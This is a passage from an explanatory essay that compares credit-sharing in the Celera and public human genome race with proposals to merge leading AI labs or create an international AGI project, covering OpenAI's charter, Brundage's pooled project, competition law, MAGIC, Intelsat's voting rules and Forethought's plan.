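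Better evidence came from an assembly Celera made in December 2001, after improving its software. This time it added only 104,000 pairs of public reads, from the ends of large fragments, to its own reads. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, 2004) presented this assembly and compared it with earlier drafts, using the public project's nearly complete 2003 sequence as the standard. The table gives the main results, rounded. The last column measures how far a draft covered the same parts of the genome as the consortium's draft of December 2000. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means one draft contained everything in the other.

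| Draft | Source of the data | Share of the 2003 sequence covered | Share of that in the right order | Overlap with consortium's 2000 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium, December 2000 | Public | 87% | 73% | – |
| Celera's whole-genome assembly, November 2000 | Both | 87% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Celera's region-by-region assembly, January 2001 | Both | 88% | 79% | 0.37 |
| Celera, December 2001 | Celera, plus public end reads | 93% | 96% | 0.21 |
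| Consortium, December 2001 | Public | 93% | 77% | – |

Celera's early drafts were clearly missing more of the consortium's draft than they should have been if Celera had merely reconstituted the public data and added a little. Its whole-genome assembly of 2000 was no more similar to the consortium's draft than the later one made almost entirely from Celera's own reads. Celera based its biological findings on its region-by-region assembly, which was noticeably more similar to the consortium's draft. That similarity fits the complaint that this assembly had followed the consortium's map.

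Istrail and colleagues concluded that Celera's data could produce a high-quality sequence independently of the consortium. This slightly overstates their result, because they still used some public reads and needed landmark maps to place sequences on chromosomes. Most of them also worked for Celera, its sister company or institutes that Venter had founded, so they were hardly neutral. But their central result is persuasive. When they added the public sequences to Celera's data and used the same software, they recovered only 3.4% more of the genome.

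The method also did better than some experts had feared. Before the race, the geneticist Maynard Olson predicted that it would leave more than 100,000 separate components, far too many to place on chromosomes. Celera's first whole-genome assembly had 118,968, even though it used the public data, but the assembly of December 2001 had only 4,940. By 2004 most new genome projects used the shotgun method, and the consortium's leaders had expected it to be useful for drafts. It seems that Celera could have produced a good draft almost alone but had not done so when it shared the honours.

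The Bermuda Principles gave Celera an advantage, because it could add the consortium's data to its own every day, while the consortium would have had to subscribe to see Celera's. Celera's scientists did not report placing its assemblies in the main public database until their 2004 paper. Waterston and colleagues generously concluded that Celera's speed showed how valuable open data could be. A developer that builds on another lab's published AI weights gains a similar head start. Celera's 2001 sequence contained both groups' work, but it wasn't a joint project, because the groups had agreed only to appear together at the announcement.

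### Four ways to decide who was first

The two groups tied because they chose the announcement date together. They could have chosen almost any day that summer, so the tie shows very little about their progress.

The consortium published its paper a day before Celera, in the issue of *Nature* dated 15 February 2001. Celera's appeared in *Science* on 16 February. Most people would call that a tie too, and a forecasting question with no rule for near-ties would have been hard to resolve. But if publication means letting people read the sequence, the consortium was months ahead. It had been posting its data all along, whereas Celera promised academic scientists free access only when its paper came out.

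The consortium also has the better claim to the first independent result, because Celera's 2001 draft needed the consortium's data and the consortium's draft did not need Celera's. A stricter test would require that neither group had any help from the other side. Venter pointed out at the White House that both had used an automated sequencing machine developed by PE Biosystems, the company that had invested in Celera. PE Biosystems was thus a supplier to the public project, rather like Lab B in the hospital puzzle, but few people would say that this made the consortium's sequence less its own.

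It is harder to judge which group's genome was more complete, because neither had finished in 2001 and their drafts covered about the same amount. Celera's draft was better ordered, with half of its sequence in linked stretches more than 3.56 million letters long, compared with 0.27 million for the consortium's. The consortium kept working and declared the genome complete in April 2003. By then it had sequenced 99% of the gene-containing DNA, though The Scientist reported that about 400 gaps remained.

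If winning required a sequence with no gaps, the credit would go to a different group, Nurk, Koren and colleagues. Their 2022 paper, *The complete sequence of a human genome*, covered every chromosome except the Y from end to end. Eugene Myers, who had defended Celera's independence twenty years earlier, was a co-author.

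## Proposals to merge the leading AI labs

Celera and the public genome project worked as rivals until a few weeks before their joint announcement. OpenAI's charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, instead commits the company to stop its own attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and help a careful rival if that rival is about to build it first. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Others have since proposed that the leading labs pool their work for the final stage of development, but no lab has agreed to do so.

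### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It made this commitment because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

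That trigger is a forecast that nobody can measure, and OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chances from outside with little information. The promise also applies only if the rival is ahead. Two equally close labs, each convinced it was leading, could both keep going without breaking such a promise.

The charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is close enough, careful enough and committed to the right values, so presumably OpenAI does. It would have an obvious interest in deciding that the rival isn't. An outside panel would be more credible, but it would need access to both companies' secrets.

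It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to do. "Stop competing" presumably means ending its own training runs aimed at AGI, though it might still sell existing products. "Assisting" could mean anything from lending a few safety researchers to handing over chips and weights. OpenAI could reasonably claim to be a joint builder if it handed over chips and weights, but lending only researchers would make it a helper on another lab's system. OpenAI doesn't ask for joint credit in its charter, because it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed. Its president, Greg Brockman, has said much the same: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

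Brockman's remark appears in an open letter by Not For Private Gain, which argued for keeping OpenAI under the control of its nonprofit. According to the letter, OpenAI's legal purpose, set out in its articles of incorporation, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and building AGI is secondary. A rival lab could probably not sue to enforce the charter's promise, because the charter is a public statement and not a contract with other labs. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, have more influence. OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, among others. An attorney general could perhaps argue that racing a careful rival violates OpenAI's charitable purpose, but OpenAI could reply that humanity would benefit most if OpenAI won.

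OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company incentives that favour a good outcome. But the promise is not among the five principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published on 26 April 2026. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That conclusion is a little too strong, because *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not withdraw the charter, and OpenAI's website still carried the charter in June, including the promise.

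Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is much weaker than the charter's promise, since companies can collaborate on a safety problem and still compete. He also says OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its principles change, but he gives no reason for leaving out the charter's promise. That promise formally stands, but another lab would be unwise to rely on it.

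### Hassabis and Brundage on pooling the work

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other major AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he replied. He had long hoped that as AGI approached, researchers would collaborate in "an international CERN equivalent for AI" and "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". He hoped philosophers, social scientists and economists would help decide what people want from the technology.

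New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces these remarks from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who pointed out that it was easy for Hassabis to give this answer because nobody expects every competitor to agree. Hassabis himself conceded that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". He did not say who would hold the weights, who would own the results, or whether Google would stop training its own models. The comparison with CERN doesn't settle these questions, because CERN has no product to sell.

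By April Hassabis was asking for less. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a London event where he called for more international coordination on safety, but again said that geopolitics made it very hard. He noted that Google DeepMind was only one of several leading developers, including Chinese labs. In July he proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release, The Straits Times reported. That proposal would leave the labs separate, though he may still want a CERN for AI.

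Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposes that companies and countries combine resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. He offers this plan as a sketch in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (around the end of 2024). He thinks the idea has lacked support mainly because nobody has worked out a detailed version.

The partners would begin with security by developing chips and data centres that are very hard to rob or tamper with, since any capabilities they pooled would otherwise probably be stolen. At first they might share a site's power supply and guards while each company kept its own chips. Next they would work together on safety by attacking one another's models to find weaknesses, giving outside scientists secure access, and agreeing on milestones and acceptable risks for building stronger systems. They would pool computing power,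 engineers and secret methods only after this work, to take one system, or a few, well beyond human intelligence. Finally they would distribute the benefits, for example by offering remote access or publishing weaker models.

These steps would overlap in practice, but companies could cooperate on locks and safety tests for years before any of them gave up its own leading model. Brundage expects the shared tests to create some pressure to consolidate, because they would show which designs and teams handled the risks best. In the hospital puzzle's terms, several labs in Lab A's position would compete to supply the design, and most would end up contributing people and chips to another lab's system.

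Brundage wants the United States to lead from the start, joined early by its close intelligence allies and by countries that matter to chip production, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the partners can't put off the question of China for long. He is unsure what to do about military uses. He accepts that the project could turn into a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, so he wants the partners to discuss in advance how they would wind it down. He also leaves open who could sell what the project invents, which is a serious gap because companies would need to know what they would own before they gave up their models.

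### The three options Altman described to his staff

In October 2026, Altman reportedly told OpenAI employees that a merger of the labs was one of three paths the industry was discussing. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported this on 19 October. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the remarks, according to 龙's Chinese summary, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*. Later coverage repeats The Information's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

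Altman reportedly favoured an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that monitors the use of nuclear energy. It would enforce safety standards, and the countries that build leading models would all have to cooperate. In May 2023 he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly proposed a similar body that could inspect systems, require audits and track computing power.

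He called the merger the "Demis plan", after an idea he traced to Hassabis about ten years earlier. An institution like CERN would in effect merge the main AI companies or unify their output, and would supply new models to participating countries. A full merger would leave one developer, but if the labs only unified their output through a common body, each might still have a claim to the models it had trained.

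The remaining path was the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under it, one developer would be the first to build AI that can improve itself, grow rich from it, and use the money to deprive everyone else of computing power, or "melt" their chips. Altman called this obviously terrible and said he had included it for completeness. Some employees took it as a veiled criticism of Anthropic.

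Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote. But he acknowledged that both the regulator and the merger would require a great deal of coordination between companies or governments, and said that OpenAI could not currently yield any advantage to its rivals. OpenAI's charter once promised roughly that it would be the first to stop, but a company that can't let itself fall behind is unlikely to do that. Altman may sincerely prefer a regulator, but that option would also allow OpenAI to remain independent.

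### Would a merger end the race?

The main argument for merging is that labs sharing one project have no reason to rush a model out before the others do. Infobae, a Spanish-language outlet, gave this as the purpose of the Demis plan. Brundage adds that several companies now have fairly similar capabilities, so any that slows down to fix a safety problem risks being overtaken. A single project far ahead of everyone else could take the time to fix such problems. Outsiders would also gain less by cutting corners, because even a reckless small lab couldn't close a very large gap.

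Merging the leading labs removes the race between them, but the time they gain depends on how far behind the nearest outside lab is. Suppose labs A, B and C merge when lab D is eight months behind. They can spend about eight months on safety before D catches up. If D is only one month behind, they gain very little time. They could extend their lead by pooling chips and secrets. Brundage expects pooling capabilities to speed up progress, partly because labs often surprise one another with new results, so they evidently don't all know the same things. But to gain time this way, the merged project would have to advance faster first, and its members would then have to keep their promise to slow down.

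Brundage replies that outsiders would struggle to keep up, because the project would have more engineers and would learn from published research everywhere while revealing only some of its own. It could divide its secrets among teams so that one defector couldn't take them all, though he worries that too much division would make outsiders distrust it. China is the hardest case, as it has strong engineers and is rapidly building its own supply of chips. Brundage admits that outside competitors would limit how long the project could slow down. He also can't rule out that some capabilities, such as designing new biological weapons, become dangerous at a fixed level, in which case even a competitor far behind the project could do great harm. A merger might gain useful time if it included nearly all the strongest labs, but it would be a weak safeguard without China.

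A more basic objection is that a merger would concentrate power. A customer, government or engineer who distrusts one lab can now turn to another, and a merger would remove most of those alternatives. Altman has made a version of this objection himself. In July 2026, according to Infobae, he said it would be terrible for one company, person or model to have more power than the rest of the world combined, even if this made people safer for a while. A month later, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported his warning that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI.

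Brundage agrees that a badly designed project could make this much worse. He proposes keeping the technology in one place and spreading the power over it widely. Governments and the public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves and how much risk to accept. The most important decisions would need approval from more of the partners, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them. He also wants strong protection for whistleblowers, and leaders who can lose their jobs after a serious incident.

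These are sensible precautions, but votes restrain a project only if the people who run its data centres obey them. That is more to ask than it was at CERN, where nobody could use a particle detector to overrule the member states. It would help to design security so that no small group could secretly move or use the weights, which is a good reason for Brundage to put security first. The partners would have to finish and test this security before the system became powerful, which is also when they would be most tempted to hurry.

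The leading lab would also give up more than the others by merging, and would have less to learn from them. Brundage suggests starting small, with one company contributing perhaps 1% of its computing power, a second matching that, and the first then raising its share to 3%. Companies could also sign commitments that take effect only once enough others have joined. But matching percentages would still leave labs of different sizes contributing different amounts. If Lab A has ten times as much computing power as Lab B, B would have to give 10% of its own to match A's 1%.

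Gradual exchange works quite well for computing power because partners can count it and withdraw it if others cheat. It works much less well for ideas, because a lab can't take back an explanation of its best training method, and its partners may need only a few minutes to understand it. A dishonest partner could also withhold its best work. Brundage worries that a member with a secret project might use its vote to delay the shared project while its own caught up.

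He thinks companies may still join to avoid harsh regulation or nationalisation, to earn money from governments, or for the prestige of leading an international project. Whether prestige attracts them depends on how the partners share the credit. If the public attributed the finished system to the lab whose design the project chose, the others would have given up their own models for very little recognition. The companies would probably want to agree on the name and the author list before the project chose a design, much as ATLAS settles its rules before it has a result.

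Shareholders make a merger harder. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke to his staff. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its new investors bought part of a company that might lead the industry, and many would want a high price for giving that up.

### What competition law would allow

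Even labs that wanted to merge might need regulators' permission. In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and large companies must notify the authorities before completing one. The European Commission can block a merger that would significantly impede effective competition. Combining OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would remove competition between three of the strongest developers, so regulators in both jurisdictions would almost certainly challenge it.

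Brundage, who stresses that he isn't a lawyer, believes governments would have to give the labs special permission to merge because antitrust law has no exception for safety. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978, in a case about a professional society that had stopped engineers from competing on price and argued that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. The labs' main argument for merging would be close to that claim.

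A research joint venture has better prospects than a merger. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Partners who notify the authorities also face only ordinary damages, rather than the triple damages usual in antitrust cases. But the act generally does not protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research, except where this is reasonably necessary to protect the venture's secrets. Three labs could therefore build a model together with some protection, but the act often would not cover a promise to stop training rival models, which the safety argument for merging depends on. Such a promise would not automatically be illegal without that protection.

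The European Union is more flexible on this point. Its rules exempt many research agreements between competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The partners may agree not to do competing research in the same field while the project lasts, but not after it ends. The leading labs might well exceed 25%, depending on how officials defined the market. They would then have to show that the project brought progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricted competition no more than necessary and did not eliminate competition. A project that included nearly every leading lab would have trouble meeting the last condition. If the labs set up a joint company that traded independently and permanently, the European Commission could review it as a merger.

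Safety coordination is easiest to defend when companies share test methods or information about accidents and still make their own commercial decisions. It is riskier when companies agree to delay products or limit what they build, which is why lawyers at Holland & Knight were wary of a common slowdown. Standards bodies can get some protection under the same US statute if their procedures are open and balanced, but this does not cover participating companies. EU guidelines also favour standards that are voluntary, transparent and open to all competitors.

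Congress could pass an exemption for a joint AI project, but as of October 2026 the US government was not planning to ask for new legislation. Its Superintelligence Force, which oversees the leading developers, had ruled this out, according to Infobae.

### Standards and limits without a shared model

The leading labs have so far moved towards common rules rather than building a model together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Infobae describes it as a reduced version of the merger idea, which is misleading because the labs would not build anything together.

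The three companies had first wanted a framework involving the US government. According to 李, the White House considered one, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, and officials told the three to agree on standards among themselves first. By September the organisers were discussing possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on the list. They still disagreed about whether the authority should test models itself or leave testing to others, such as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. News outlets had not reported a launch by early December.

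Competitors suspect that the authority would protect its founders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who would write the rules. The organisers expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations, but might apply the standards to them later if their models became capable enough. Those companies could then have to meet standards they had little part in writing. Open membership would answer much of this criticism and make the authority easier to defend under competition law.

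On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a statement about the dangers of moving too fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Smaller research runs would continue. Amodei also called for a federal law, because voluntary measures would not bind everyone. According to UA.News, the law would require risk assessments before each training run, outside testing, and independent assessors with the same access as employees.

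A few hours later Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

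As these outlets report them, neither statement proposes that labs build a model together. But OpenAI's statement returns to the problem behind its 2018 promise, that a careful lab can lose out to a hasty one. The charter would have OpenAI stop its own attempt and help somebody else, while the November proposal would let it keep building if its competitors accepted the same limits.

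## Proposals for one international project with a monopoly on AGI

The limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would let every lab keep building models that stay below them. Two earlier proposals would have governments forbid companies to train the most powerful models and give that work to a single international project. This goes further than a merger of companies, because a treaty could make it illegal to compete with the project, while outsiders could lawfully compete with a merged company.

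### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban everywhere else

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a treaty creating a highly secure laboratory, the only one allowed to train AI with more than a set amount of compute. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Governments that signed the treaty would order cloud companies to stop any larger run. Hausenloy et al. expect this to need no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. That seems too optimistic for developers who own their data centres, since a government would have to send inspectors or take the developer's word.

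The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, then the strongest, and redesign them so that researchers could understand them and set firm limits on what they could do. It would move on to a more capable model only after proving the previous one safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

The laboratory could be this patient only if the ban held. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer systems to cost more or do less, so in a competitive market customers would choose the unsafe ones. Countries would need a reason to accept the ban, so MAGIC would share its benefits among all members. It would start with scientific results from specialised systems, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. If it later built safe general systems, members would share the profits too. Each new member would also make the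 ban more effective.

The ban also depends on the laboratory's security, because a thief who copied one advanced model would end the monopoly. MAGIC's scientists might also find ways to get the same ability from a much smaller model, and if that method leaked, a company could apply it to the largest models it already had. So the laboratory would stay off the internet, divide its staff into separate groups and monitor their lives outside work. Scientists could go to prison for revealing secrets and could not take similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

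Security conflicts with sharing, because every country that sends scientists adds people who might leak secrets. The proposals would let many countries join the ban while only a few people did the sensitive research. This is sensible, but most members would give up their own advanced research for benefits they had little means of checking.

MAGIC would also have to keep lowering the compute limit, because better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Each cut would outlaw some work that had been legal. The original limit was already strict. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, only required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times that limit.

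*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, makes the boundary less abrupt by adding a lower limit. Companies could train models between the two limits if they first convinced a regulator that the risk was acceptable. Governments would also practise emergency shutdowns, for instance by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Miotti hoped that one major country would adopt a limit first. He also hoped that most of the leading AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but they did not. The original MAGIC paper deliberately leaves aside how to get governments to agree.

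### How Intelsat shared ownership and votes

Forethought, a research organisation, bases its plan on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that governments founded in 1964. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN and the Manhattan Project are imperfect guides because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. Intelsat, by contrast, built a commercial network that also had great strategic value.

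The United States was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the country, from building a private system mainly for rich countries. In 1962 Congress passed a law to set up Comsat, a private company with a public task. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. The company started on 1 February 1963, and its mandate was to build a global system with other countries, as COMSAT (1978) recounts in a booklet on its first fifteen years.

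American officials negotiated with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia rather than through the United Nations, where they feared Soviet delays and a rule of one vote per country. They had an interim agreement by August 1964. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) counts 15 original signatories. The treaty, published in Britain as the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), made them joint owners of the satellites. Each held ownership and votes in proportion to its share of the estimated $200 million cost.

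Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build the equipment. Under the treaty it had to look for the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread the work among member countries in proportion to their shares only when bids were about equal. Members also had free access to the inventions and technical data, so a country that won few contracts could still learn from the project.

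Shares depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share to about 60%. Later members could hold at most 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally as they joined. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1% at the start and never less than 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent with the 17% limit, because a 17% reduction would bring 60.1% down to 49.9%, which is not a majority. A minimum of 50.5% implies a starting share of nearly 61%.

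The United States had a majority of the votes but could not make every decision alone. For 14 kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed its own by 12.5 points, so it needed some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain urgent matters, the margin fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

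Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered all the inhabited continents by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its members then negotiated permanent terms, as the interim treaty required. These took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, began to move management away from Comsat, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, partly because the United States controlled the rockets its allies needed. From 1965, a White House directive prohibited American launches of rival communications satellites. Europe had its own rocket by 1979, and President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984. Much of the telephone traffic then moved to fibre-optic cables, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A monopoly on AGI would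 depend on control of chips much as Intelsat's depended on control of rockets, and it might weaken once excluded countries could make enough chips of their own.

### When the largest member can block or decide

A member's share of a weighted vote can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose members A, B, C and D hold 55, 20, 15 and 10 votes. An ordinary decision needs 51 of the 100 votes, so A can pass one alone. The other three hold 45 votes together, so they cannot pass anything A opposes.

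Now suppose that a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes, or 67. A has 55 and needs 12 more, which either B or C can supply. D can't, because it has only 10. Any group that wins with D would also win without it, so D has no influence on either kind of decision, even though it pays for a tenth of the project.

If a decision needs *q* votes out of 100, a member with *s* votes can pass it alone when *s* ≥ *q* and block it when 100 − *s* < *q*. The table shows how this applies to A as its share changes.

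| A's votes | Ordinary decision (51 needed) | Major decision (67 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Passes alone | Passes alone |
| 55 | Passes alone | Can block, needs partners to pass |
| 40 | Cannot block or pass alone | Can block, needs partners to pass |
| 30 | Cannot block or pass alone | Cannot block or pass alone |

Under these rules, a 40% cap like the American one after 1973 takes away A's control of daily business but leaves it a veto on major decisions. A founder that expects its share to fall would therefore want the list of major decisions to be as long as possible. A smaller member should care more about whether the others ever need its votes than about an extra percentage point.

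### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) draws on this history to propose a plan. It defines AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. This definition is demanding, since a system that outperformed most scientists but cost more than a cleaner would not meet it.

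The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to making chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join later. Other countries could buy in, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion, but the companies would have no vote.

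| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States, with 52%, could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would need another 15 percentage points, which is the other founders' combined share. Forethought also proposes requiring six of the nine founders to agree, so any four could block a major decision even if the United States reached two-thirds without them.

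The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits that last safeguard and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the entire 23% and their non-voting shares weren't counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. Leaving out the equity reserved for non-members as well would raise the American share to 78%. Forethought presumably intends the American vote to stay at 52%, but a real treaty would have to specify how to count votes.

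The project would choose one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and later superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt, and would own the resulting models. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is justified by a lead large enough to let the project slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought also wants the project to start early, because on current trends the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments may find it hard to spend that much on one project.

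The monopoly is narrower than MAGIC's. Member countries would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, unless the project approved them and could check that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. A company might therefore get permission to train a very large model for medicine. A related idea is to restrict only the most dangerous abilities and encourage useful ones such as forecasting, but Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says it is uncertain whether this is technically possible.

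Countries outside the project would have a strong incentive to accept the limit. Those that observed it and did not attack members would be "in good standing" and would share the reserved 10% of equity, half divided equally between countries and half by population. They could also buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose these benefits and could not trade with members in anything related to AI. This could be a very good offer for a small country, but China or Russia might see it as an order to rely on a rival's promises.

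Forethought lists several reasons for the United States to take part. Allies could share the costs, provide talented researchers and guarantee supplies of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival system. These threats seem extreme now, but Forethought expects allies to consider them more seriously if they think they could soon lose all influence. It also thinks American leaders would make larger concessions if they expected AI to improve itself very quickly, though it thinks they probably won't expect this.

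The draft treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first, and an expert committee could decide whether AGI had arrived. Copying Intelsat's temporary terms could work against the smaller members. In 1964 the Europeans accepted weak terms because everyone expected the American lead to shrink before the next negotiation. AGI might make the United States much stronger, so its partners could have less bargaining power after AGI is developed than before. They should probably secure the most important permanent terms at the start.

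Forethought's author tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but is sure that many details are wrong. The main worries are that the arrangement would be very unusual, officials might run it badly, and it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The author also concedes that such a small group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. The author does not currently plan to continue this line of research. The proposal is most useful as a draft to have ready in case a crisis suddenly makes governments willing to discuss an international project.

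### What could go wrong with a single project

A monopoly relies heavily on one organisation's judgement. If several labs train models in different ways, a mistake in one lab's safety methods may not affect the others, and a rival may notice it. A single project would lose that check. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and would consider a network of up to ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership. Each extra site would give spies another way in, so the network would be somewhat less secure than a single site.

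As with a merger, customers would also lose their alternatives and the competition that keeps prices down. Forethought's plan would give outside countries cheap access, but the project could later raise its prices or withdraw a service. If the project became the slow bureaucracy that Brundage fears, an unlicensed rival might overtake it.

Some of these risks depend on how the project is run. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests safeguards for an AGI project controlled by the US government. A board of technical experts would have to approve four steps by a supermajority: the start of pre-training, the move to post-training, the first internal use, and any later expansion of the model's access. At each step, the developers would have to present evidence that continuing was safe. Any member of the technical staff could briefly pause a training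 run, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Staff could also challenge a decision anonymously through a representative. Like Brundage, she notes that a single project could pause without worrying about domestic competitors, whereas Anthropic has allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival gets ahead.

These measures would make a careless mistake less likely, but they only partly answer the case against a monopoly. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether governments should centralise development, and her paper does not address the concentration of power. She also admits that the project may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can produce convincing evidence that they are safe. The board would then have to keep saying no for a long time, under pressure from the government that created it. Her design lets the American president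 stop a run but gives foreign partners no such power. An international project would need board members from several countries, with staff who could inspect the work for themselves.

### When the host country keeps the results

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows how a junior partner can lose access once a project succeeds. British scientists had done important early research, and in August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which joined Britain's programme to the much larger American one. The two governments promised not to use the bomb against anyone else, or give information about it to others, without each other's consent. Churchill left it to the American president to decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. British scientists then went to work in American laboratories, including Los Alamos.

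In 1946, a year after the bomb was first tested successfully, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prevented American officials from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised in the Quebec Agreement, which was secret. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it first tested in 1952. It did not regain close nuclear cooperation with the United States until 1958.

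A published treaty would be harder to overlook than a secret agreement between two leaders, although in American law a later act of Congress can override a treaty. The physical arrangements mattered at least as much. The main factories and laboratories were in the United States, so Britain had nothing to withdraw once Congress changed the rules. Its scientists came home with valuable knowledge and had several years to use it, whereas a junior partner in an AGI project might be hopelessly behind within months.

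Forethought's proposal includes safeguards against this danger. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could unlock them.

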